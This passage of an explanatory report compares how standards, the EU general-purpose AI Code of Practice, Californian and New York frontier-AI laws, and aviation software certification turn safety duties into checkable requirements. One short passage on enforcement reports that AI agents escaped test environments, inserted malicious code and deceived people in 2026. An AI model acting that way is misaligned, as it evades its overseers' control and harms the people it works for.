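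Validation tests whether the requirements suit the product's intended purpose. The firm might have recruiters at two employers try the software, using the instructions that customers will receive, and find that they rarely read past the first ten names. The requirement about the top fifth would then be the wrong one, and the firm would have to change either the requirement or the way the product presents its list. The firm must complete validation before sale and decide how often to repeat it.

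By the end, the firm has a statement of purpose, a set of requirements with a record of who approved them, a specification, and plans and results for both kinds of test. CMS also recommend a traceability matrix, a table that links each legal duty to a requirement and each requirement to a test. Their list of common failings includes firms that never turn the law into requirements anyone could test. With these papers, an auditor can ask:

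- Which of the requirements deals with accuracy, and which with human oversight?
- Who approved them, and was that before the first sale?
- Did the firm set the five-point limit before it ran the test?
- Can somebody else repeat the test and get the same gap?
- Is the version that passed the version now on sale?
- What did the firm do when the recruiters stopped at ten names?

The assessor can find a definite answer to nearly all of this in the file. For hiring software, the assessor will usually be an employee or consultant of the provider, since the Act lets most providers of high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body.

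The draft's only example about recruitment describes consulting workers and their representatives as "essential" for learning which effects to investigate. But the clause it illustrates states only that the provider "should consider" consultation, so a firm that consults nobody still conforms to that clause.

### Where the translation stops

The draft contains no value to compare with the firm's limit of five points, so the auditor has no clause to cite against it. A competitor that allows a gap of ten points would conform too if its records were as orderly. The auditor can still ask whether anyone reviewed the limit for adequacy and how it relates to the firm's risk analysis.

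The arrangement also penalises firms that set stricter limits. With a gap of 3.6 points, a firm that had set its limit at three would have failed its own test and would have to correct the software or explain itself, while the firm with the ten-point limit has nothing to correct. The draft also doesn't specify how many people a test must include. With 1,000 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere from slightly in women's favour to nearly eight points against them (a 95 per cent confidence interval). An auditor might object that good practice calls for a bigger sample, since test plans must be "aligned with best practices", but would have no number to cite.

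The specific figures in the draft, such as the deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days for reporting different types of serious incident, come from the Act.

### The companion drafts

An annex to the draft refers providers to other standards for the substance of each requirement. The one on risk management, prEN 18228, sets no limit on harm, though it would be the natural place for one. Providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its scope statement, which iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reproduces with the opening pages of the May 2026 draft. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context, based on the current values of society. The procedure for setting the criteria has its own clause in prEN 18228 and an annex on fundamental rights. The firm with the ranking software can't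 look up society's values, but it can follow that procedure, and an auditor can check that it did.

This draft is also some way from finished. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the German public enquiry closed only on 11 November 2026, and the iTeh Standards catalogue gives a publication date of 30 March 2027.

For accuracy, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 referred to the second part of prEN 18229, the "trustworthiness framework". The committee has since reorganised that series. Accuracy now has its own Part 4, on which DIN opened a project in August 2026, though DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness" above a scope statement about transparency. The scope statement for Part 4 in *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards experts, covers terminology, concepts, requirements and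 guidance for any sector, but mentions no accuracy level. Meanwhile, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers providers a non-binding guide to robustness, which it plans to update as the standards develop.

The dataset draft, prEN 18284, comes closest to providing a common measure. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, it defines metrics and methods for assessing whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. A shared metric would let an auditor compare two firms' data, though the scope statement sets no minimum score.

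The bias draft, prEN 18283, covers concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, this includes, in the context of the Act, bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". In the hiring example, the specification would come from the software firm and the employer, not from the applicants who would bear the bias.

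The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, covers solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", according to the Lithuanian standards body's description of its scope. This wording is close to that of the Act.

The risk management draft explicitly states that it does not set a threshold, and the published scopes of the other drafts mention none. Their full texts could still contain a figure, and any of the drafts may change.

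### Should a cross-sector standard contain thresholds?

A single pass mark for accuracy would have to suit software that ranks applicants, marks exams or helps run a gas network. The right figure can change even for one product, as it did for the retina software. A mark strict enough for the most dangerous use would keep harmless products off the market, while lowering it to suit every use would protect hardly anyone. For a ranking, there may not even be an agreed right answer to count errors against. A fixed number would also become outdated as the technology improved, and firms might stop improving once they reached it.

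The critics' doubts about letting a standards committee settle value judgements are another reason to leave the numbers out.

Leaving the limits out of the standard, however, lets the provider set them, and the provider gains from lenient ones. This also fits badly with the reason for rejecting the menu of controls in ISO/IEC 42001. Under EN 18286 a firm must test its product against a limit but can choose that limit, and the choice can matter more to the applicants than the requirement to test.

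The presumption covers only the quality management system, so an authority that finds a ten-point gap too wide can still act under the Act's other articles or under discrimination law. For now, this answers much of the complaint, provided the authority has the data and expertise to decide for itself how wide a gap is acceptable.

The reply will be weaker once the Commission cites a standard on accuracy. If that standard also lets providers set the required level themselves, a provider that followed the procedure and met its own level could claim the presumption of conformity for accuracy itself, and the authority would have to prove that the level was inappropriate.

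The argument against a universal pass mark seems sound, but it does not justify everything the drafts may leave open. A cross-sector standard could specify how firms measure a gap between groups, how large a test must be and how they report the uncertainty, without setting an acceptable gap. Article 15 already requires providers to declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. If firms used common measures, an employer could use those declarations to compare products, and a regulator could see which firm had chosen a lenient limit. The limits would have to come from documents that each cover a single use, such as hiring, but none of the ten subjects in the Commission's request to the standards bodies is limited to one use.

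## Codes of practice and company safety frameworks for general-purpose models

The standards that the Commission has requested do not cover general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can do many different tasks and that other firms build into their products. The AI Act's strictest rules for these models concern "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act does not set a threshold for how safe or secure the model must be.

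The missing detail comes from a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, and from companies' own safety frameworks. The Code requires each company that signs it to have such a framework, and new laws in California and New York also require these frameworks.

### Why there is no standard to follow

A technical standard is most useful when different laboratories can apply its tests and get the same result. Few such tests exist for the risks that worry legislators most. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, describes safety benchmarks for general-purpose models as still in development. These cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

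Evaluators can't directly test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they rely on proxies. They might give the model written questions about virology, or compare how well novices plan harmless laboratory work with and without its help. A model could do well on the questions and still be of little use to the novices. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, points out that providers also use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their results hard to compare.

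The Joint Research Centre suggests combining two triggers, a model's general capabilities and its results on safety benchmarks. Only models that pass a capability threshold, or that are meant for high-risk fields, would undergo the more rigorous and expensive safety evaluations. This would save effort, though it depends on the benchmarks being reliable.

Meanwhile, companies had been writing their own rules. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced similar documents, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish one. A typical framework describes a dangerous capability, such as substantially helping a novice make a known pathogen, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place before it releases a model with that capability. Regulators who could not yet write a standard could build on these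 frameworks. This fits the advice of Schuett and colleagues to begin with principles and become more specific as practice matures.

### What the Code asks for

The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to general-purpose models broadly, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of that text, includes a statement by the chairs who led the drafting. They worked for nine months, through several rounds of comments, and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, most of them well behind the frontier.

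The chapter contains ten commitments, each divided into measures that state what a signatory will do.

| Commitment | What the provider undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Write, follow and update a document on how it manages systemic risk |
| 2. Risk identification | Determine which systemic risks the model poses |
| 3. Risk analysis | Evaluate the model, estimate each risk and monitor the model after release |
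| 4. Risk acceptance | Decide whether the risks are acceptable and whether to proceed |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Make the model and its behaviour safer |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protect the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model report | Explain to the AI Office why releasing this model is acceptable |
| 8. Responsibility | Decide who in the company manages systemic risk, and give them resources |
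| 9. Serious incidents | Track and report them |
| 10. Documentation | Keep records and publish summaries where needed |

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

Measure 1.1 lists what the framework must contain. Suppose a provider is training a model that might soon help with biological weapons. Its framework could schedule a quick automated test every time the computing power used in training doubles. The provider must justify its choice of these *trigger points*, as the Code calls them. It must also define *risk tiers*. At the lower tier, the model might help a novice no more than a search engine does, while at the higher one it might let a biology graduate complete steps that normally need a specialist. For each tier, the framework outlines safeguards such as filters on dangerous questions and identity checks for researchers who need unfiltered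 answers.

The provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and give its assumptions. It must state whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

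Before release, the provider carries out a full assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses each one and compares the results with its acceptance criteria. If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. In a model report to the AI Office, the provider describes the model, the test results and the chosen safeguards, explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, and states what would undermine that reasoning. The framework covers the company's general approach, and officials can use the report to see whether the company applied it to a particular model.

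The Code requires every signatory to assess four categories of risk, one of which covers biological weapons. The company's risk tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. But the company decides where each tier begins and which risks are acceptable, much as the provider of hiring software chose its own five-point limit.

Unlike the draft of EN 18286, the Code has one external benchmark for such limits. Its recitals state that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If most rivals test whether their safeguards withstand expert attackers, a provider that asks a few employees to try will have to justify that choice. This benchmark is weakened because the same small group of companies largely determines the state of the art.

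### What signing the Code achieves in law

Following the Code has a weaker legal effect than following a cited standard. Article 55(2) of the Act lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. But the presumption of conformity applies only to cited harmonised standards, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) wrongly states that compliance with the Code also gives this presumption.

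If the Commission doubts that a provider's tests for biological risk are adequate, a provider that has followed the Code can offer its compliance as evidence. Following a cited standard would shift the burden of proof to the Commission, but following the Code does not.

The evidence should still carry considerable weight. The Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate in August 2025, and the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow it. The Commission also takes commitments under a code into account in enforcement, as *The AI Act's GPAI Code* noted while the text was still a draft. This includes setting fines, which can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

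Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. According to GovAI, the Code also informs how the Commission assesses those means, so officials may compare a company's practices with the Code even if the company refused to sign. The Act originally allowed the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the EU, but the 2026 amendments removed that power.

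### One measure in detail: who is responsible for the risk

Commitment 8 starts from the principle that a company should take responsibility for the risks it creates, but compliance with that principle is hard to check. Measure 8.1 splits it into four responsibilities and describes a way to allocate them that the Code will presume to be sufficient.

| Responsibility | The task | Who would hold it |
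|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | The executives who run research and products |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners, check their work and assess the risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
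| Assurance | Tell the board whether the whole arrangement is adequate | The head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

Banks have long used a similar division, known as the "three lines" model. The trading desk owns the risk of its trades, a separate risk department monitors the desk, internal audit checks both, and the board oversees them all. The aim is that nobody is the only judge of their own work. (A company that adopts the allocation in the table has met Measure 8.1 for the purposes of the Code. It has not gained a presumption of conformity with the Act.)

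The wording still leaves companies with questions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by its digital directorate DG CNECT on 28 October, sets out how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. Most of the report is about Measure 8.1, which needs the most clarification. The report examines the ordinary meaning of the words first, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the measure's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law: *proportionality*, which means that a duty should demand no more than its aim requires, and *effet utile*, which means that lawyers should avoid a reading that deprives a provision of its practical effect. The report then compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses the legal analysis and this comparison to derive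 priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

For example, a company might appoint its head of research as chief risk officer too. Read literally, the main text of Measure 8.1 may permit this, since the company has clearly defined both responsibilities and may fit them to its own structure. The surrounding text suggests otherwise, because its sample allocation of responsibilities keeps the executive who monitors risk out of research. The measure's purpose also weighs against the appointment, since someone whose success depends on releasing models is badly placed to monitor the risks of releasing them. Proportionality might justify the appointment at a company with forty employees, especially as the Code allows simpler compliance for small firms, but would hardly justify it at one of the largest developers.

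Once a lawyer has settled such points, an assessor can ask questions with definite answers. The text of Commitment 8 would support these, for example:

- Which executive owns the biological risks of this model?
- Does the person who monitors those risks also run research or product development?
- Can the head of internal audit report to the board without going through the chief executive?
- How much computing power did the safety team request for its tests, and how much did it get?
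- Does the framework sent to the AI Office describe the same allocation as the company's internal records?

The question about computing power comes from Measure 8.2, which requires that those responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing resources. Measure 8.3, on a "healthy risk culture", is harder to turn into questions. An assessor can read the whistleblowing policy and survey the staff, but a company can have a good policy and still have a culture in which nobody dares to delay a launch. Even under Measure 8.1, a company could answer every question satisfactorily while its chief risk officer has no real influence. A record of each time that officer objected to a release, and of what the company then did, would be better evidence.

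Completing the Commission's checklist gives a provider no legal presumption, but it probably makes a dispute less likely, because the AI Office belongs to the directorate that published the checklist.

Other guidance on the Code includes GovAI's nine recommendations on biological risk, some of which cover "trusted access" programmes. These programmes can change a model's risk profile but get less consistent attention than ordinary releases. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on how qualified and how independent outside evaluators should be. For companies that have to draft a whole framework, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) provides a sample written for an imaginary developer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, based it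 mainly on the Code, and its section on responsibility follows Measures 8.1 to 8.3 in order. METR also drew on a Californian law, SB 53, so a developer could adapt one document for both the EU and California.

### California and New York: the company's promise as the rule

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework".

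The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and risks from using the model inside the company. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

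The duty to comply makes the framework's commitments enforceable. Suppose a developer writes that it will not release a model above its "high" threshold for cyberattacks until an outside team has tried and failed to break the safeguards. If it then releases such a model without the outside test, it has broken the law, even though the law itself does not require that test. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

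The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, which enacted them in March 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's, with a duty to publish a framework and follow it. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

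Supporters of this approach argue that it turns vague promises into enforceable ones and requires little technical knowledge from the state. A company that broke a voluntary commitment used to risk mainly its reputation. Now an official can compare what the company wrote with what it did, without deciding how safe a model should be. The company can also revise the details faster than a legislature could.

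Companies have a reason to promise only what they can easily do. A developer that promises an outside test takes on a legal risk that a rival avoids by promising to "consider" one. The hiring software firm had the same reason to set itself a lenient limit.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by its own safety framework. OpenAI had classed the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity, and the group said that the framework required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself at that level. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to act autonomously over long periods. An outside group could make this accusation only because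 the framework was public and binding. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous wording it benefits from, and it could clarify that wording by weakening the requirement.

Companies have also loosened their promises. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic cited the speed of its competitors and the lack of government action, so its decision is weak evidence that SB 53 caused the change. The decision does show that a company can abandon a central promise while the law is in force, provided that it publishes and explains the change.

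The reply therefore seems right about how demanding the promises will be. California requires companies to address a list of topics and publish what they write, so customers, employees and journalists can see when a company weakens its promises, but neither requirement sets a minimum level of safety. The supporters are right about conduct, since a company must now do what it wrote until it changes the text. The EU's Code goes further on paper because it combines the company's own criteria with the state of the art, and because the AI Office can question those criteria.

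### Scores and first enforcement

Independent scoring suggests that the state of the art in these documents is rather low. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company with a thin framework may do more in practice than it has promised.

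The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Enforcement was to begin a year later, to give providers time to work with the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Days before that grace period ended, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code of Practice (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

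Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92, and request corrective measures under Article 93. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests under Article 91 on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In summer 2026, AI agents escaped from their test environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people, according to remarks by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, reported in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these incidents at AI companies as the first real test of the rules. By 24 November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents,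 according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). The Commission asks such questions to gather evidence, and they do not establish that either company broke the Act.

The AI Office may be too small for the work. When the Code appeared, its chairs called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole, with higher pay and faster recruitment. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) also says that the Code's success will depend on the capacity to enforce it. By October 2026 the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

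*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone may not be enough. Companies decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, so the AI Office has to enforce the Act against definitions that are partly the companies' own. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. If two companies reported that a model was below their biological risk threshold, an official could then see that one had stopped after a written test while the other had gone on to trials with novices. The AI Office could begin collecting this information before any taxonomy or standard exists by sending every provider the same questions under Article 91.

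## Aviation: evidence graded by the severity of failure

An airliner manufacturer has much less freedom than an AI company to decide which risks are acceptable and when it has tested enough. Aviation regulators grade each possible failure by how severe its effects would be. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and how much evidence the manufacturer must produce. This method works well for software that engineers write line by line, as long as the grade is right. Part of the method does not work for machine learning, and regulators have not yet agreed on a replacement for that part.

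### From "extremely improbable" to a list of objectives

Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations sets out the principle for large aeroplanes, and Europe has a very similar rule. A catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable, and no single failure may cause it. A failure condition is a state of the whole aeroplane, such as the loss of all braking, and not just a broken part. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, explains how to comply in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The method it describes is one acceptable means of compliance, and a manufacturer may propose another.

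"Extremely improbable" means that nobody expects the condition to occur in the entire operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. This corresponds to a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure to a target of no more than one accident caused by aircraft systems in 10 million hours. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each one gets a hundredth of that allowance.

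The target is strict but still allows some accidents. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million flight hours. Over that time, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would cause 0.06 accidents on average, and 100 such conditions would cause six.

Hardware can reach such figures through duplication. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. But the calculation is wrong if one cause, such as ice, can disable both. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. It also wants the numbers to supplement engineering judgement.

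The next document in the chain is ARP4754, the engineering society SAE International's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. Engineers list each system's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and grade the effects by severity. That grade sets the assurance level, from A for the most dangerous failures to E for those with no effect on safety. The design can change the level of individual parts. For example, if a catastrophe would require two independent systems to fail, the manufacturer may be able to develop both to level B instead of one to level A.

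Software has its own standard, DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published in 2011 as the third revision of a 1982 text. It sets objectives, which are results that the developer must achieve and document.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target probability per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
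| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be reliable | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | Every decision, with each outcome |
| C | Major: significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³, for reference | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | No set amount |

The probabilities apply to the failure condition, not to the software itself.

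Suppose a program must sound a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet, the flaps are set for landing and the wheels are not down. The developer writes this as a requirement, links it to the code that implements it, and links each line of code back to a requirement. The developer must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. Testers write tests from the requirement, then measure which code the tests run. At level C, each statement must run at least once. At level A, the tests must also show that altitude, flaps and wheels can each change the outcome on their own, which takes at least four tests. If some code never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

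Level A has only two more objectives than level B. The larger difference is independence. Someone other than the developer must check about 30 objectives at level A, compared with about 18 at level B.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

It might seem simpler to run the software for a long time and count the failures. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than λ, the tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 0.05:

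T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, T is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the software changed, the earlier hours might no longer count as evidence. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match those in service, which is hard to ensure for rare combinations of weather, faults and pilot actions.

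Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about how confident a tester can justifiably be. If a program has run for 10,000 hours without failing, and there is little other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running another 10,000 hours without failing.

Duplication does not help much either, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Different teams could write separate versions, but Knight and Leveson (1986) found that such versions do not fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, probably because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that testing could not establish failure rates as low as aviation requires, with or without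 multiple versions.

DO-178C therefore controls how developers write and check the software. Testing is still a large part of the work, but its purpose is to find mistakes, not to measure a failure rate.

### What process evidence is worth

Critics object that a record of careful work does not show that the product is reliable. No experiment has shown that software meeting 71 objectives fails a hundred times less often than software meeting 69. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so engineers can't put "level A" into a probability calculation as if it meant a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Instead, they calculate the probability of hardware failures and treat the assigned level as sufficient for the software.

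Defenders of the standard point out that investigators have attributed few, if any, fatal airliner accidents to code that did not do what its requirements said. But mistakes do get through. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth suddenly pitched up and climbed because a software error let a navigation unit use data from a sensor it had already recorded as faulty. The crew recovered control. It is also hard to credit the safety record to the standard alone, because airliners have backup systems and trained crews, and manufacturers reuse designs whose faults have already shown up in service.

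The critics seem right that the process provides no number. But each objective makes a particular kind of mistake harder to miss, such as a requirement that nobody implemented or a branch that nobody tested. The process gives good evidence that the code matches its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements describe a safe aircraft. Whether they do depends on the earlier work of imagining failures and grading them by severity.

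### The Boeing 737 MAX

That earlier work failed on the 737 MAX. Boeing had fitted the 737 with larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was at a high angle to the oncoming air. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). When a sensor's reading of this angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

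On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crew struggled to counter it until the aircraft hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported that Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". This grade set a target of at most one such activation per 100,000 flight hours. The rule that no single failure may cause the condition applies only to catastrophic conditions, so MCAS could rely on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, the grade also meant that Boeing did not have to do its more rigorous failure analyses.

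The FAA's definitions separate major failures from hazardous ones partly by whether the crew can still do their work reliably, so the grade depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice the nose moving, pull back on the controls, correct the stabiliser and, if necessary, follow an existing checklist to switch off its motor. Its engineers allowed about four seconds for pilots to recognise the problem and respond.

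Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but it did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause that movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and made the control column shake to warn of a stall. The crews had to diagnose several apparent problems at once, and before the first crash Boeing's flight manuals did not explain MCAS. A US House of Representatives committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic.

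MCAS originally worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed a second signal from acceleration sensors, and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, removed the second signal, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. Boeing kept the same severity grade without a full reassessment, reasoning that pilots would correct each activation.

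The US Transportation Department's inspector general (2020) found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. Some FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed said they did not. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), concluded that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function.

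US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on the agency's behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The House committee reported that an authorised Boeing employee had agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an older system, after colleagues warned that calling it new might increase the certification and training work. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of Boeing's authorised employees reported possible undue pressure.

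The FAA needs to delegate because it has too few specialists to check every part of an airliner. Its own engineers might also have accepted the assumption about pilots, since its guidance allowed similar ones, so delegation probably did not cause the original mistake. But it left fewer people outside Boeing who might have noticed that the function on the aircraft no longer matched the one in the safety file. Those who remained depended on Boeing, which had a strong commercial reason to avoid new training.

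Investigators did not find that the MCAS software had departed from its requirements. Raising it to level A would therefore have produced more evidence that it met flawed requirements, unless the higher level had also led Boeing to change the design. The version the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both sensors and normally activates only once per event. The FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them, as Congress had instructed in a 2020 law.

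### Why machine learning breaks the method

For the wheel warning, an engineer could point to the lines of code that implement each part of the requirement. Suppose instead that a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image. Its developer trains it on many labelled images, adjusting its weights until the answers are good enough. No weight corresponds to "recognise a wet runway at dusk", so nobody can trace that requirement to a part of the network or explain what each weight is for.

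Code coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage. A tester could satisfy the measure with one photograph of a runway on a clear day without learning how the network performs in fog.

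The requirements are also incomplete. The developer can specify how often the network must find the runway, but the training images largely determine what it treats as a runway. If they include few snow-covered airports, the network may fail in snow even though each step of the programming was correct. Developers also usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on smaller hardware in the aircraft. The conversion can slightly change the network's outputs.

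A network with fixed weights can give the same answer to the same image every time, and the aviation standards for ordinary software still apply to the code that runs it. The difficulty is predicting what the network will do with an untested image.

This problem can sometimes be avoided. A newer collision-avoidance system for aircraft, ACAS X, looks up its advice in large precalculated tables that are hard to store on certified hardware. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes research that uses neural networks to compress the tables. The compression loses some information, so researchers have proposed a hybrid design, called Safety Net, that keeps the compressed data correct. This works because the original table supplies the right answers, but no such table exists for every view of a runway.

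### Europe's answer: assurance of the learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has tried to extend aviation's existing method to the data and training used in machine learning. Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI, published in March 2024, sets objectives for machine learning that assists people or works with them. The paper is not law, but EASA can apply it to a particular project through special conditions.

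Its main idea is *learning assurance*, the planned work that gives adequate confidence that a developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained model must meet its requirements, perform well on new data (generalisation) and tolerate disturbances in its inputs (robustness).

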